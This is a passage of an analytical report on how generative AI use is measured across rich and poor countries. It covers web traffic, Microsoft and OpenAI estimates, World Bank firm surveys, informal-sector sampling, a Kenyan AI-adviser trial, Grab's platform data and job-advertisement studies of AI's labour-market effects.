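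OpenAI does not operate in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, according to OpenAI's *Signals data* (2026), so many people there probably connect to ChatGPT through VPN servers abroad. This lowers the figures for their countries and raises them for the countries where the servers are.

China distorts the upper-middle-income average most. It has 18 per cent of the world's people but produced 1.1 per cent of ChatGPT visits, partly because ChatGPT is unavailable there and Semrush captures little traffic from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. At the group's usual 7.8 visits per user, China's 47.2 million visits would have come from about 6 million of its roughly 1.3 billion internet users. Leaving China out would raise the upper-middle-income share from 5.8 to about 13 per cent. The published average therefore does not represent China or countries such as Brazil and Mexico.

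Semrush counts only the phone app use it can observe, and it misses chatbots inside messaging services such as WhatsApp because using them doesn't produce a visit to ChatGPT's website. Many people in poorer countries have a phone but no computer, so the traffic data probably miss more personal use there. The data also miss AI built into business software, which is probably more common in rich countries. The first omission probably makes the gap in AI use between rich and poorer countries look larger than it is, and the second probably makes it look smaller. Their combined effect is unknown.

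Leaving out rival chatbots matters most when estimating AI use in middle-income countries. ChatGPT received 77 per cent of visits to the 60 most popular AI tools in April 2025. Upper-middle-income countries, including China, produced 40 per cent of the traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, but 24 per cent of ChatGPT's. Counting rivals would therefore narrow the measured gap in AI use between these countries and rich ones. Low-income countries produced almost none of DeepSeek's traffic, so there is no sign that counting it would narrow their gap.

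Liu and colleagues write that the gaps look similar across all 60 tools, with 1.9 monthly visits per internet user in high-income countries and 0.08 in low-income ones. But their figures for ChatGPT alone are 1.95 and 0.08, and all 60 tools together cannot have fewer visits than one of them. The figures given for all 60 are probably ChatGPT's. If so, they are not evidence about the other 59.

### Microsoft's estimates from Windows computers

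Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, start from the share of Windows users who open any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They ignore anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded computer activity a month. They then have to estimate how many people own a computer and how many use AI on a phone:

desktop users = share of Windows users who use AI × device factor

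mobile users = desktop users × ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic

all users = desktop users + mobile users − overlap

The researchers calculate the overlap between desktop and mobile users by multiplying the two shares, which assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more or less likely than others to use it on a phone. They are probably more likely to, so the calculated overlap is too small and the total somewhat too high.

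The device factor depends on the number of computers and tablets per working-age person. Microsoft sets it to 0.1 for the country with the fewest devices per person and raises it linearly to 1 at the 90th percentile of countries. If the lowest level is 0.01 devices per person and the 90th percentile is 1, a country with 0.1 devices per person gets a factor of 0.18, nearly twice its actual ratio. If 30 per cent of that country's Windows users use AI and its mobile traffic is 1.5 times its desktop traffic, the estimate is 5.5 per cent for desktop plus 8.2 per cent for mobile, minus 0.4 per cent for overlap, or about 13 per cent of working-age people. With a factor of 0.1, it would be about 7 per cent.

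Misra and colleagues added the minimum because they thought the estimates for countries with few computers would otherwise be unrealistically low, but it probably makes those estimates too high. The method also assumes that general web traffic can be used to predict how readily people who use only a phone take up AI, based on the rate among computer owners. In a poor country, computer owners are likely to be richer and better educated than most people.

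Where few customers share their data with Microsoft, the company blends the local figure with the world average, which pulls the estimate towards that average. For a country with half the average sharing rate, the two figures count equally. This mostly affects parts of Europe. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. The list of services also leaves out Doubao, Kimi and Tencent Yuanbao, which together received nearly a third of China's visits to AI tools in May 2025, so Microsoft probably undercounts AI use in China.

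Microsoft has too little data for 36 of the 147 economies, so it uses a regional average for them. Nigeria, Ghana, Niger and Burkina Faso all have the same 2025 figure, 8.71 per cent. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns readers about these identical values. In Burundi, the East African average implies that 55 per cent of people online use AI, a higher share than in Norway. More likely, the average does not fit Burundi because it has far fewer people online than its neighbours.

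In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The share was 27.5 per cent in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, because it grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points in less than a year. The ratio between the two shares hardly changed, with the North's share 1.75 times the South's in the first half of 2025 and 1.79 times in early 2026.

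### OpenAI's records of its own users

Every message reaches OpenAI's servers, whether it comes from a browser or the phone app, so OpenAI does not have to guess which devices people use. It samples messages, locates them by IP address and ranks countries by messages per person. These locations may be wrong for VPNs and mobile networks, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. Because the ranking counts messages instead of users, a shared phone does not lower a country's position. The ranking leaves out business accounts, rival chatbots and the countries where OpenAI does not operate.

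OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. The country map still shows only ranks, so readers can see which countries use ChatGPT more but not by how much.

OpenAI stated in August that the adoption gap was closing, and pointed to Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, which had risen most in the ranking. This is weak evidence, because a country can climb by overtaking its neighbours while the leaders move further ahead. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives better evidence, showing that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with low human development. But fast growth from a tiny base can still leave a wider absolute gap. If one country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 4 and another from 10 to 25, the ratio falls from 10 to about 6 while the difference grows from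 9 users per 100 people to 21, so OpenAI and Microsoft can both be right.

The Harvard Gazette (2025) also reported that middle-income countries were adopting ChatGPT faster than the wealthiest economies, but its examples, South Korea and Chile, are high-income countries.

### How eight middle-income countries rank

The table compares the two methods for eight large middle-income countries. The traffic column shows each country's share of ChatGPT visits divided by its share of world population, so 1 means average use. Ranks among the eight are in brackets.

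| Country | ChatGPT visits relative to population, April 2025 | Working-age people using AI, Microsoft 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 2.8 (1st) | 13.4% (7th) |
| Colombia | 2.1 (2nd) | 20.4% (1st) |
| Brazil | 2.0 (3rd) | 15.6% (4th) |
| Philippines | 1.3 (4th) | 17.1% (2nd) |
| Mexico | 1.1 (5th) | 16.7% (3rd) |
| Indonesia | 0.7 (6th) | 11.7% (8th) |
| India | 0.4 (7th) | 14.2% (6th) |
| China | 0.06 (8th) | 15.4% (5th) |

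Peru falls from first to seventh, and China moves from far behind the others to about the same level as Brazil. Brazil has nearly twice Mexico's traffic per person but a slightly smaller share of AI users in Microsoft's data. Part of the difference is real, since a country where fewer people use AI more often will rank higher on visits than on users. Microsoft's adjustments for computers and phones could account for much of the rest.

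OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks Brazil 42nd in the world and Mexico 54th, which supports the traffic data on both countries. However, the ranking also measures how much people use ChatGPT rather than how many people use it. The Dominican Republic ranks 44th, just behind Brazil, but Microsoft's 2025 estimate for it, 22 per cent, is well above its estimate for Brazil.

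Misra and colleagues cite Google searches for ChatGPT to support their estimates, and name Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as countries with exceptionally high interest. But the searches contradict Microsoft's estimate for Sri Lanka, which is only 6.2 per cent, or 12 per cent of people online, among the lowest in Asia.

### A 36-fold gap in use and a threefold gap in exposure

On the ILO index, the share of exposed jobs is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. If use differs 36-fold, the kind of work people do cannot explain most of the gap. The obvious explanation is that poor countries lack the skills, reliable networks or capable institutions to be ready for AI.

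The inference does not extend to developing countries as a whole. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) also gives a threefold gap, in jobs at risk of automation, but between high-income countries and all low- and middle-income countries. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about 5 per cent of internet users in low- and middle-income countries used ChatGPT, so the gap in use between the same two groups was less than fivefold. Without China it was about 3.5-fold, only slightly wider than the gap in jobs at risk.

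Those figures leave out everyone who is offline, while measures of exposure cover all workers. Per inhabitant, ChatGPT use was nearly seven times as high in high-income countries as in developing countries, or a little over five times as high excluding China. Much of the shortfall in middle-income countries therefore comes from people who have no internet access rather than from internet users who don't use AI.

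The gap in use is harder to explain by measurement error in low-income countries. For it to match the gap in exposure, about 8 per cent of internet users there would have to use ChatGPT, and Semrush would have to be missing more than nine in ten of those ChatGPT users. Even if shared phones hid a third of users, half of the rest used only the app, and double counting made the rich-country figure a quarter too high, the gap among internet users would still be more than ninefold. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries are online, so the unadjusted gap per inhabitant is about 120-fold.

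Microsoft's figures suggest that an error of this size is possible. They imply that 17 per cent of people online in Rwanda and 23 per cent in the Gambia use AI, close to the 20 per cent average for countries with better internet access. Both countries are low-income, and Microsoft estimated each separately rather than using a regional average. If Microsoft is right, people in low-income countries lack internet connections rather than interest in AI, as Misra and colleagues conclude. But the minimum device factor inflates these estimates. Claude's records, which need no such adjustment, show 18 times as much use per working-age person in the United States as in Nigeria, which is richer than Rwanda or the Gambia. Use in low-income countries is probably lower than exposure alone would predict, but nobody can say whether it is lower by a factor of two or ten.

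Even an accurately measured shortfall in ChatGPT users would not show that low readiness caused it. People may have the skills to use ChatGPT but be unable to afford the data, or find that it works badly in their language. Liu and colleagues find that countries with higher incomes and more people online added more ChatGPT users per inhabitant between 2024 and 2025, while faster fixed broadband made no detectable difference. Fixed broadband speed is a poor measure of infrastructure where most people connect by phone, and income may be a proxy for other conditions, as it may be for Claude use.

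## The World Bank's AI survey of firms and the businesses it leaves out

Web traffic and usage records show how much people use chatbots, but rarely whether people use them to run a business. The World Bank therefore asked businesses directly for its *World Development Report 2026*. Its Enterprise Survey on AI Adoption covers 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan.

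In the six developing countries, an average of 20 per cent of firms had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. AI agents and AI that automates a firm's processes were rarer, used by 10 per cent of firms in the developing countries and 24 per cent in the United States.

The survey includes only formal firms with five or more workers. Most people in poorer countries work in smaller or unregistered businesses, often alone, so the survey has no information about their use of AI.

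### Results by size and country

| Size of firm | Chatbots, six developing countries | Chatbots, US | Agents or automation, six developing countries | Agents or automation, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% | 14% | 42% |
| All surveyed firms | 20% | 34% | 10% | 24% |

The gap with the United States is much wider among larger firms. Larger firms are also somewhat more common in the United States, but this explains little of the overall gap. If the developing countries had the American mix of firm sizes, their chatbot figure would rise only from 20 to about 21 per cent.

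Jordan and India count equally in the six-country average. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria report rates similar to those of American firms. If both countries were at exactly 34 per cent, the other four would average 13 per cent. India is one of those four and has more workers than the other five combined, so an average weighted by workers would probably be below 20 per cent. The smaller samples are also imprecise. A result of 20 per cent from 360 firms has a margin of error of at least four percentage points.

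The high rate of AI use among Nigerian firms in the World Bank's survey can be consistent with Anthropic's records, which show far less Claude use per person in Nigeria than in the United States. The survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI, and nearly all Nigerian workers are informal, mostly outside the kind of firm that the World Bank surveyed.

Among Nigerian firms that keep mainly handwritten records, 21 per cent use AI, mostly through chatbots on mobile phones, so a business can start using a chatbot before it computerises its accounts. This is encouraging for very small businesses, although the firms surveyed are registered and have at least five workers.

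### A different figure for American firms

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a survey in which between 17 and 20 per cent of U.S. businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, about half the World Bank's 34 per cent.

The World Bank and Census Bureau surveys cover different businesses and ask different questions. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, the Census Bureau includes employers with fewer than five workers, and most of its questions refer to the previous two weeks. Comparing its result with the World Bank's 20 per cent for developing countries would wrongly suggest that the gap had disappeared. Comparisons between countries are therefore reliable only when the figures come from the same survey.

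The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that about 40 per cent of firms in emerging markets used AI in June 2025, twice the later Enterprise Survey figure. But its sample was more than 2,200 companies backed by the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, or by funds the corporation invests in. In Nigeria, the think tank CSEA surveyed 528 firms that already used digital technology, all in Lagos, Rivers State or Abuja. Such selective samples help researchers study how early users apply AI, but they overstate how common it is among firms generally.

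### Which businesses the World Bank could draw

The AI survey went back to firms that had taken part in the World Bank's regular Enterprise Surveys. According to the World Bank's *Methodology*, researchers draw those firms from official lists where possible, usually the national statistical office's, and otherwise from lists kept by tax or licensing authorities or business associations.

In India, interviewers telephoned firms in March and April 2026. They interviewed 1,355 firms, about one in eight of the 10,479 in the regular survey (World Bank, 2026). The World Bank adjusted the weights so that the smaller sample would still represent the original population. If firms that like new technology were more willing to answer questions about AI, the Indian figure could still be too high.

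The survey covers manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hotels, restaurants and some other services. It leaves out farms, banks, schools, hospitals and government offices. It also omits call centres, which have their own code under office support in the international industry classification. Adding farms would lower measured AI use, while adding banks and call centres would probably raise it.

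In poorer countries, the survey leaves out more businesses because of their size than because of their industry. The World Bank states in the same report that almost 90 per cent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and that more than half of all workers there are self-employed. The survey covers a few of these businesses, since a registered shop with seven workers is eligible, but it excludes everyone who works alone.

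The World Bank uses its survey to argue that very small businesses can start benefiting from AI right away, citing the share of firms with 5 to 19 workers that use chatbots. These firms are registered and have staff, so their experience is weak evidence about a trader who works alone.

### How far 20 per cent could be from the whole economy

A simple formula shows how much the missing businesses matter:

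AI use among all workers = (share of workers in surveyed firms × AI use there) + (share of workers elsewhere × AI use there)

Suppose that firms of the kind the World Bank samples employ 20 per cent of a country's workers, and that 20 per cent of those workers use AI. These AI users make up 4 per cent of all workers. The share of all workers who use AI is then 4 per cent if nobody else uses it, 8 per cent if 5 per cent of other workers use it, and 20 per cent if other workers use it at the same rate as those in the sampled kinds of firms.

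This example treats 20 per cent of firms as if they were 20 per cent of workers, but the two shares can differ widely. If one firm has 100 workers, four others have ten each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 20 per cent of firms use AI, but 71 per cent of workers are in a firm that uses it. If only two people in that firm's office use the chatbot, 1.4 per cent of all the workers use AI.

The upper figure also assumes that AI use is no higher outside the surveyed firms than in them. Workers outside them include bank clerks, teachers and civil servants, who may use AI more. If every worker outside the surveyed firms used AI, the total would be 84 per cent, which is unrealistic, but the survey data alone are not enough to rule it out.

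Other evidence suggests a figure in the lower half of the 4 to 20 per cent range. The World Bank finds that better managed, more innovative and more productive firms are more likely to use AI, and the smallest businesses in poor countries usually score badly on all three. But AI use does not always keep falling as firms get smaller. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the smallest American firms use AI more than their size alone would predict. This pattern may not apply in poor countries, because very small businesses there are mostly farms, shops and food stalls, while many in America are professional practices.

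### Finding businesses that are on no list

Researchers normally draw a random sample from a list, but few countries have a list of unregistered businesses. India and Rwanda run censuses that include them, according to the World Bank's *Gathering data on populations that are hard to reach*, but such censuses are expensive, so they are infrequent. Street sellers also move around, and some businesses operate only in certain seasons.

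For its Informal Sector Enterprise Surveys, the World Bank instead divides a map of a city into squares, typically 150 metres on each side, and chooses some at random. Interviewers walk through each chosen square and list the informal businesses they find. If they find more than a set number, they also search the eight surrounding squares, as the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Small Samples, Big Insights* explains. They keep going outwards until no new square exceeds that number. They then interview a random selection of the listed businesses for 20 to 25 minutes each.

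This method, called adaptive cluster sampling, saves work because informal businesses tend to be close together. World Bank researchers tested it on census data from Eswatini, where they knew the number of informal businesses. It often needed much less fieldwork than a simple random sample of squares to reach the same precision.

It also makes crowded places more likely to enter the sample. Suppose a city has 100 squares and researchers draw ten. An isolated square has a 10 per cent chance of selection. A market that fills four neighbouring squares enters the sample if any of the four is drawn, which happens about 35 per cent of the time. Without a correction, the market's traders would count about 3.5 times as much as businesses in the isolated square, so researchers give businesses with a higher chance of selection a lower weight.

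### What the interviewers walk past

The weights cannot correct for businesses that interviewers never notice. *Surveys on Informal Enterprises* (Koolwal 2026), a brief for WIEGO, compares the World Bank's informal surveys with surveys that start from households. In Kumasi, Ghana, the Bank's area-based survey counted about 68,000 enterprises, while a household survey of the same area in the same year found about 120,000. In Tamale, the counts were 21,000 and 89,000.

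Home-based businesses are the easiest to miss. In the World Bank's Indian survey, 14 per cent of informal businesses operated from home, compared with 44 per cent in a government survey whose interviewers listed businesses by visiting households. The two surveys define registration differently, so overlooked homes explain only part of this difference. The World Bank's *Nepal Informal Sector Enterprise Survey Questionnaire 2024* (2024) tells interviewers to approach every structure in a square, including households, which should reduce the number of home-based businesses missed if interviewers follow the instruction.

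It is hard to say how these omissions would affect an estimate of AI use. An interviewer in the street would miss both a woman who rolls cigarettes at home, who may have no use for a chatbot, and someone who sells clothes online from a bedroom, who may use one every day.

The formal and informal surveys can both miss some businesses. Koolwal notes that the World Bank's informal survey leaves out businesses registered with any authority, local or national. It therefore excludes a food stall with a municipal licence and two workers, which is also too small for the main survey. The World Bank runs a third survey for registered businesses with one to four workers, but it has covered only 35 economies.

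### Do surveys of informal businesses ask about AI?

The World Bank does not describe any of its informal-sector surveys as covering AI. The general topics listed in its *Methodology* include electricity, suppliers, finance, staff and sales. According to Koolwal, the surveys also ask about technology adoption, and some countries add their own questions, so a local questionnaire may mention AI.

The World Bank had released AI surveys for nine economies by October 2026, according to its *Data Updates*. These included Malaysia and Türkiye, whose results came too late for the *World Development Report*. All nine follow up on surveys of formal firms. In September and November, the World Bank also released informal-sector data for cities in Afghanistan, Laos, Sri Lanka and Yemen, and for São Tomé and Príncipe, but it did not mention AI in the announcements.

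A 20-minute interview could easily include a question about chatbots, but measuring a chatbot's effect on the business would be much harder. In the Indian survey of informal businesses, about 20 per cent of owners did not know their sales in the previous month, and about 30 per cent did not know their sales, their hours of operation, or both. Even if a chatbot raised such a business's sales by a tenth, the survey might not detect the increase. Around 40 per cent of owners also reported not having enough electricity, which could limit their use of AI whatever its benefits.

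### Asking workers instead of firms

Household surveys do not require a list of businesses, and they can reach both traders who work alone and clerks whose employers have not declared them. They can also record AI use that an employer does not know about.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026 and finds large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and within Europe. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms explain an important share of these gaps. Those differences are much larger between rich and poor countries, so the American and European results cannot replace surveys in poorer countries.

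Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* reports that 57 per cent of respondents in a US survey used generative AI for personal purposes, but only about one in five used it at work. That distinction is less clear for the self-employed. A market trader who asks a chatbot about school fees and tomato prices on the same phone may describe both as personal use, and a survey limited to AI use "at work" would then miss the question about tomato prices.

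Some countries already run surveys that could collect better data. In a mixed survey, interviewers first use a labour-force survey to identify people who run a business, then interview some of them again about sales, costs and profits. Adding a question about AI to both stages would let researchers compare AI use among formal and informal workers and see which businesses use it. Koolwal reports that the ILO is developing new methods for surveying informal businesses, and that the World Bank planned an experiment in Kenya for late 2026 on how sampling and question wording affect the results.

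### An AI adviser for 640 Kenyan businesses

Successful owners may be more likely to try AI, so a survey that finds users doing well does not show that AI helped them. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem with a randomised trial of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs.

The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The owners worked in areas such as food and drink, farming and car washing, and 80 per cent had never used generative AI. Half could use WhatsApp to consult an adviser built on GPT-4, while the other half received a standard business guide (ICTworks, 2024).

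The researchers found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports opposite results for two groups. Businesses that were already doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the AI adviser, while those doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. If the groups were the same size, these effects would average to a gain of about 2.5 per cent, which is hard to detect with 640 businesses whose income varies a lot.

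The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they put into practice. The World Bank gives a partly different explanation, reporting that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice, while stronger ones used the chatbot to get more tailored advice. The first part fits the published findings, but the second fits less well, because the researchers did not find that differences in the advice explained the result. The World Bank also says the adviser improved business performance except among less profitable businesses, which is too favourable a description of a trial with no detectable average gain and a loss among the weaker half.

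Economists who measure AI's benefits by national totals can miss the losses. Suppose a business earning $1,000 a month gains 15 per cent and one earning $200 loses 10 per cent. Their combined income rises from $1,200 to $1,330, or by about 11 per cent, even though the poorer owner has lost $20.

The models available in 2026 are far better than GPT-4 was in 2023, and may give more useful advice. But they would not necessarily help owners choose which suggestions to follow, and the two groups differed in that choice. The trial also gave owners free access to an adviser in an app they could already use, so it cannot show how many would have found and adopted such a tool themselves.

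### Grab's records of drivers and merchants

Digital platforms have detailed records of some workers whom business surveys miss. Grab, a Southeast Asian company that offers rides, deliveries and loans, can see when its drivers work and what they earn through the app. In *AI and the Informal Economy* (2026), its chief executive, Anthony Tan, uses these records to argue that AI already helps informal workers. He reports that one in four micro, small and medium-sized businesses on the platform uses Grab's AI assistant for merchants, and credits the assistant with a 15 per cent rise in sales.

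Grab has a commercial interest in these results. Merchants also choose whether to use the assistant, and owners of growing businesses may be more likely to try it, so some of the extra sales might have come without it. The Kenyan researchers avoided this selection problem by assigning the adviser at random.

Grab's figure of one in four is higher than the 17 per cent of small formal firms that use chatbots in the World Bank's survey. The two figures are not comparable, because Grab offers the assistant to merchants who already take orders through an app, while the World Bank's sample includes firms with no online sales.

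Grab also uses AI to assess borrowers from their earnings on the platform. It lent $3.2 billion to drivers and merchants in 2025, and according to Tan, 68 per cent of the borrowers had never had formal credit. This is good evidence that platform records can replace the payslips that informal workers lack. Showing whether the borrowers became better off would require data on their debts and their income outside Grab.

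Drivers' average earnings per hour online rose by 5.5 per cent in the same year. Tan attributes higher earnings partly to AI that predicts demand and matches drivers with jobs, but earnings also depend on fares and customer numbers. The average can also rise without any driver earning more, if low-earning drivers leave the platform.

Platform workers are also not representative of informal workers as a whole. A Grab driver needs a smartphone, a vehicle and an account, which many farm labourers and street sellers do not have. Platform records omit competitors who lose business to the platform. If Grab's AI sends drivers to the busiest streets and a motorcycle taxi driver without the app loses passengers there, Grab's data will include its drivers' higher earnings but not the other driver's loss.

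## Job advertisements as a measure of jobs lost to AI

Surveys of how many firms use AI don't measure how many workers those firms have stopped hiring. In the United States, economists can look for signs of reduced hiring in payroll records. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes a Stanford study of such records. The study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations than in others, largely because of weaker hiring.

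Payroll records leave out undeclared workers, and few poorer countries have records that researchers can use. Economists comparing many countries therefore count online job advertisements, which the labour market data firm Lightcast collects and sorts by occupation. These counts suggest that AI has reduced demand for some office work in high-income countries, but show no clear effect in the average poorer country.

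### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

The number of advertisements rises and falls with the economy, so a simple count before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot isolate the effect of AI. Researchers instead compare occupations that AI could easily replace with occupations that it could not, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in advertisements for replaceable occupations − change in advertisements for other occupations

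Suppose advertisements for typists rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a month while those for electricians rise from 1,000 to 1,170. Advertisements for typists are then 6 per cent lower than if they had grown as fast as those for electricians. A researcher would report this gap as a 6 per cent fall, even though employers are advertising for more typists than before.

The method assumes that demand for typists and electricians would have changed at the same rate without AI. That is doubtful for this period, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms cut back on hiring. Researchers can test the assumption with an event study, which repeats the comparison for each month or quarter and shows whether demand for the occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT.

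### Results from 84 countries

Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu made this comparison in *Who Takes the Hit?*, which the World Bank lists as a background paper for its 2026 report. They used 555 million Lightcast advertisements from early 2021 to mid-2025, covering 84 countries, half of them high-income. According to a summary by AMRO (2026), which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, they allowed for each occupation's exposure to generative AI and its sensitivity to interest rates.

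They allowed for exposure because AI cannot replace every job exposed to it. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu, had applied the same approach to American job advertisements.

In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable half of occupations fell by an average of 5.8 per cent relative to the rest, and the gap widened over time. In low- and middle-income countries the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

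Huang and colleagues also found larger effects in richer countries. Among countries with similar incomes, effects were larger in those with more generative AI use, more schooling, better English or more specialisation in digital services trade. The researchers conclude that low adoption has so far protected workers in poorer countries. This is plausible, but a country with educated, English-speaking office workers probably also advertises more of its jobs online, which would make any effect easier to detect.

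### "No effect found" and "no effect"

A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real effect. Suppose the estimate for poorer countries were a fall of 1 per cent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The 90 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 4 per cent. That range would include both no effect and an effect as large as the one in rich countries.

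An average over 42 countries can also hide large effects in a few of them. The World Bank cites a study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 that found substantial displacement, mostly in entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and jobs for highly educated workers. The Bank also warns that the available data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries, and that displacement could grow as adoption spreads.

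The World Bank also reports that the most AI-exposed sectors increased their share of employment in developing countries between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of that period preceded ChatGPT's release, so the increase shows how important these sectors were as a source of new jobs, but not whether generative AI has since eliminated any.

### Fewer advertisements in South Asia

In *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, World Bank economists found clearer effects in the region using 28 million Lightcast job advertisements from 2020 to 2025. They counted the advertisements for each detailed occupation in each month, then estimated how the counts changed after ChatGPT's release depending on an occupation's exposure to AI. They controlled for lasting differences between occupations and for changes that affected every occupation in the same month.

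Monthly job advertisements fell by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and that it can readily replace. Advertisements for call-centre agents fell by 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators, who have little exposure. Advertisements for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose work is exposed but still needs a person, followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs.

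A separate analysis of 196,202 South Asian firms produced a much smaller figure, 1.6 per cent. The World Bank describes this as the decline in job postings after ChatGPT, but according to a note to the chart, it is the change associated with moving from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the range of AI exposure. Total job advertising could therefore have grown over the same period.

The occupations at greatest risk account for about 7 per cent of South Asian jobs. If they also accounted for 7 per cent of advertisements, a 20 per cent fall in advertisements for those occupations would reduce total advertisements by 1.4 per cent. Their share of advertisements is probably higher, because employers rarely recruit farm labourers online.

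Hiring slowed more in globally connected firms, especially multinationals, than in firms with no foreign customers. The World Bank suggests this is because multinationals can easily move automated tasks to another country and because local firms have been slower to adopt AI. Both explanations fit the data, but the analysis does not distinguish between them.

The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), the full report on these results, covers Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. It describes most people in the region as farmers or workers in small informal businesses, often without enough work. The advertisements reflect hiring in the rest of the economy, which is much smaller.

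### Work that nobody advertises

Job advertisements don't capture jobs that are filled through personal contacts. If an owner who would have found a bookkeeper through a cousin uses a chatbot instead, the number of advertisements stays the same. Advertisements also miss self-employed people. Someone who types forms for clients outside a courthouse may lose half of those clients to a free phone app without any change in the number of vacancies.

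Even in registered firms, advertisements record plans to hire, not dismissals, pay cuts or shorter hours. If a company dismisses ten clerks and does not plan to replace them, its advertisements stay the same. Another company may stop advertising for clerks without dismissing any.

Online advertisements can show the correct percentage fall in hiring even if they omit many jobs, provided that advertised and unadvertised jobs change at the same rate. If half of all clerical vacancies appear online and clerical hiring falls by a tenth everywhere, online advertisements also fall by a tenth. In South Asia the rates probably differ, because the connected firms that cut hiring most are also likely to advertise online. The 20 per cent fall may therefore overstate the percentage decline for all office workers, including informal ones. But a count of missing advertisements would leave out every informal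 job that disappeared.

The spread of online recruitment can also hide a decline in demand for workers. If employers move clerical vacancies from newspapers to websites faster than they move vacancies for electricians, online advertisements for clerks will grow faster even if total demand for clerks is falling. This problem is greater in countries where online recruitment is still new.

### Reweighting by wage workers

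Rich countries have far more advertisements per worker in Lightcast's data, so they dominate any simple total. When the World Bank compares demand for AI skills, it tries to correct for this by weighting the figures using each country's ratio of advertisements to wage and salaried workers. In its weighted figures for the first half of 2025, the share of jobs requiring AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

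Suppose country A has 10 million advertisements and 20 million wage workers, while country B has 1 million advertisements and 40 million wage workers. AI skills appear in 1 per cent of A's advertisements and 0.3 per cent of B's. Pooling all the advertisements gives 0.94 per cent, because ten of every eleven come from A. Weighting each country by its number of wage workers gives 0.53 per cent.

The Bank's wording could also mean that countries with more advertisements per wage worker get more weight. In the example, that weighting would give 0.97 per cent, even closer to the figure for the country with better data.

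Neither version corrects for gaps within a country. If only large firms in B's capital advertise online, giving B more weight means those firms represent all 40 million wage workers. The weighting also leaves out the self-employed. The World Bank describes this weighting for AI skills, but not for its estimate of displaced jobs.

### When 100 lost jobs add two points to unemployment

Unemployment is an obvious alternative, since labour-force surveys cover informal workers too, but it rises little if most displaced workers take informal work.

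Suppose a town has a workforce of 1,000, of whom 50 are unemployed. AI replaces 100 clerks in formal jobs, and 80 of them start trading in the street.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal jobs | 300 | 200 |
| Informal jobs | 650 | 730 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 70 |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 7% |
| Informal share of employment | 68% | 78% |

The town has lost a third of its formal jobs, but unemployment has risen by only two percentage points, a rise that a bad harvest could also cause. If ten of the unemployed clerks give up looking for work, they leave the workforce and the unemployment rate falls to 6.1 per cent.

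The existing traders also earn less. If 200 people already sold goods in the street and customers spend no more than before, the 80 newcomers reduce average takings by 29 per cent. A survey of earnings, hours and type of employment could detect this, particularly if it covers the same people twice.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* (Paul, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares AI exposure with national unemployment in 133 countries between 2010 and 2024. Only the last two years are entirely after ChatGPT's release. In countries with more informal employment, unemployment would also barely change if workers such as clerks lost their jobs, so a weak relationship between exposure and unemployment would be poor evidence that AI had done little harm.

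Unemployment is a more useful measure where educated young people wait for formal jobs instead of taking informal ones. According to the World Bank, youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 per cent in some countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and is concentrated among educated people entering the labour market. If AI reduced hiring in the service export industries of Egypt, Jordan or Morocco, some of the effect would probably appear in the unemployment figures for young graduates.

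### A model with formal and informal work

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how a fall in the price of AI moves people between formal and informal work. The model is designed to resemble a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal.

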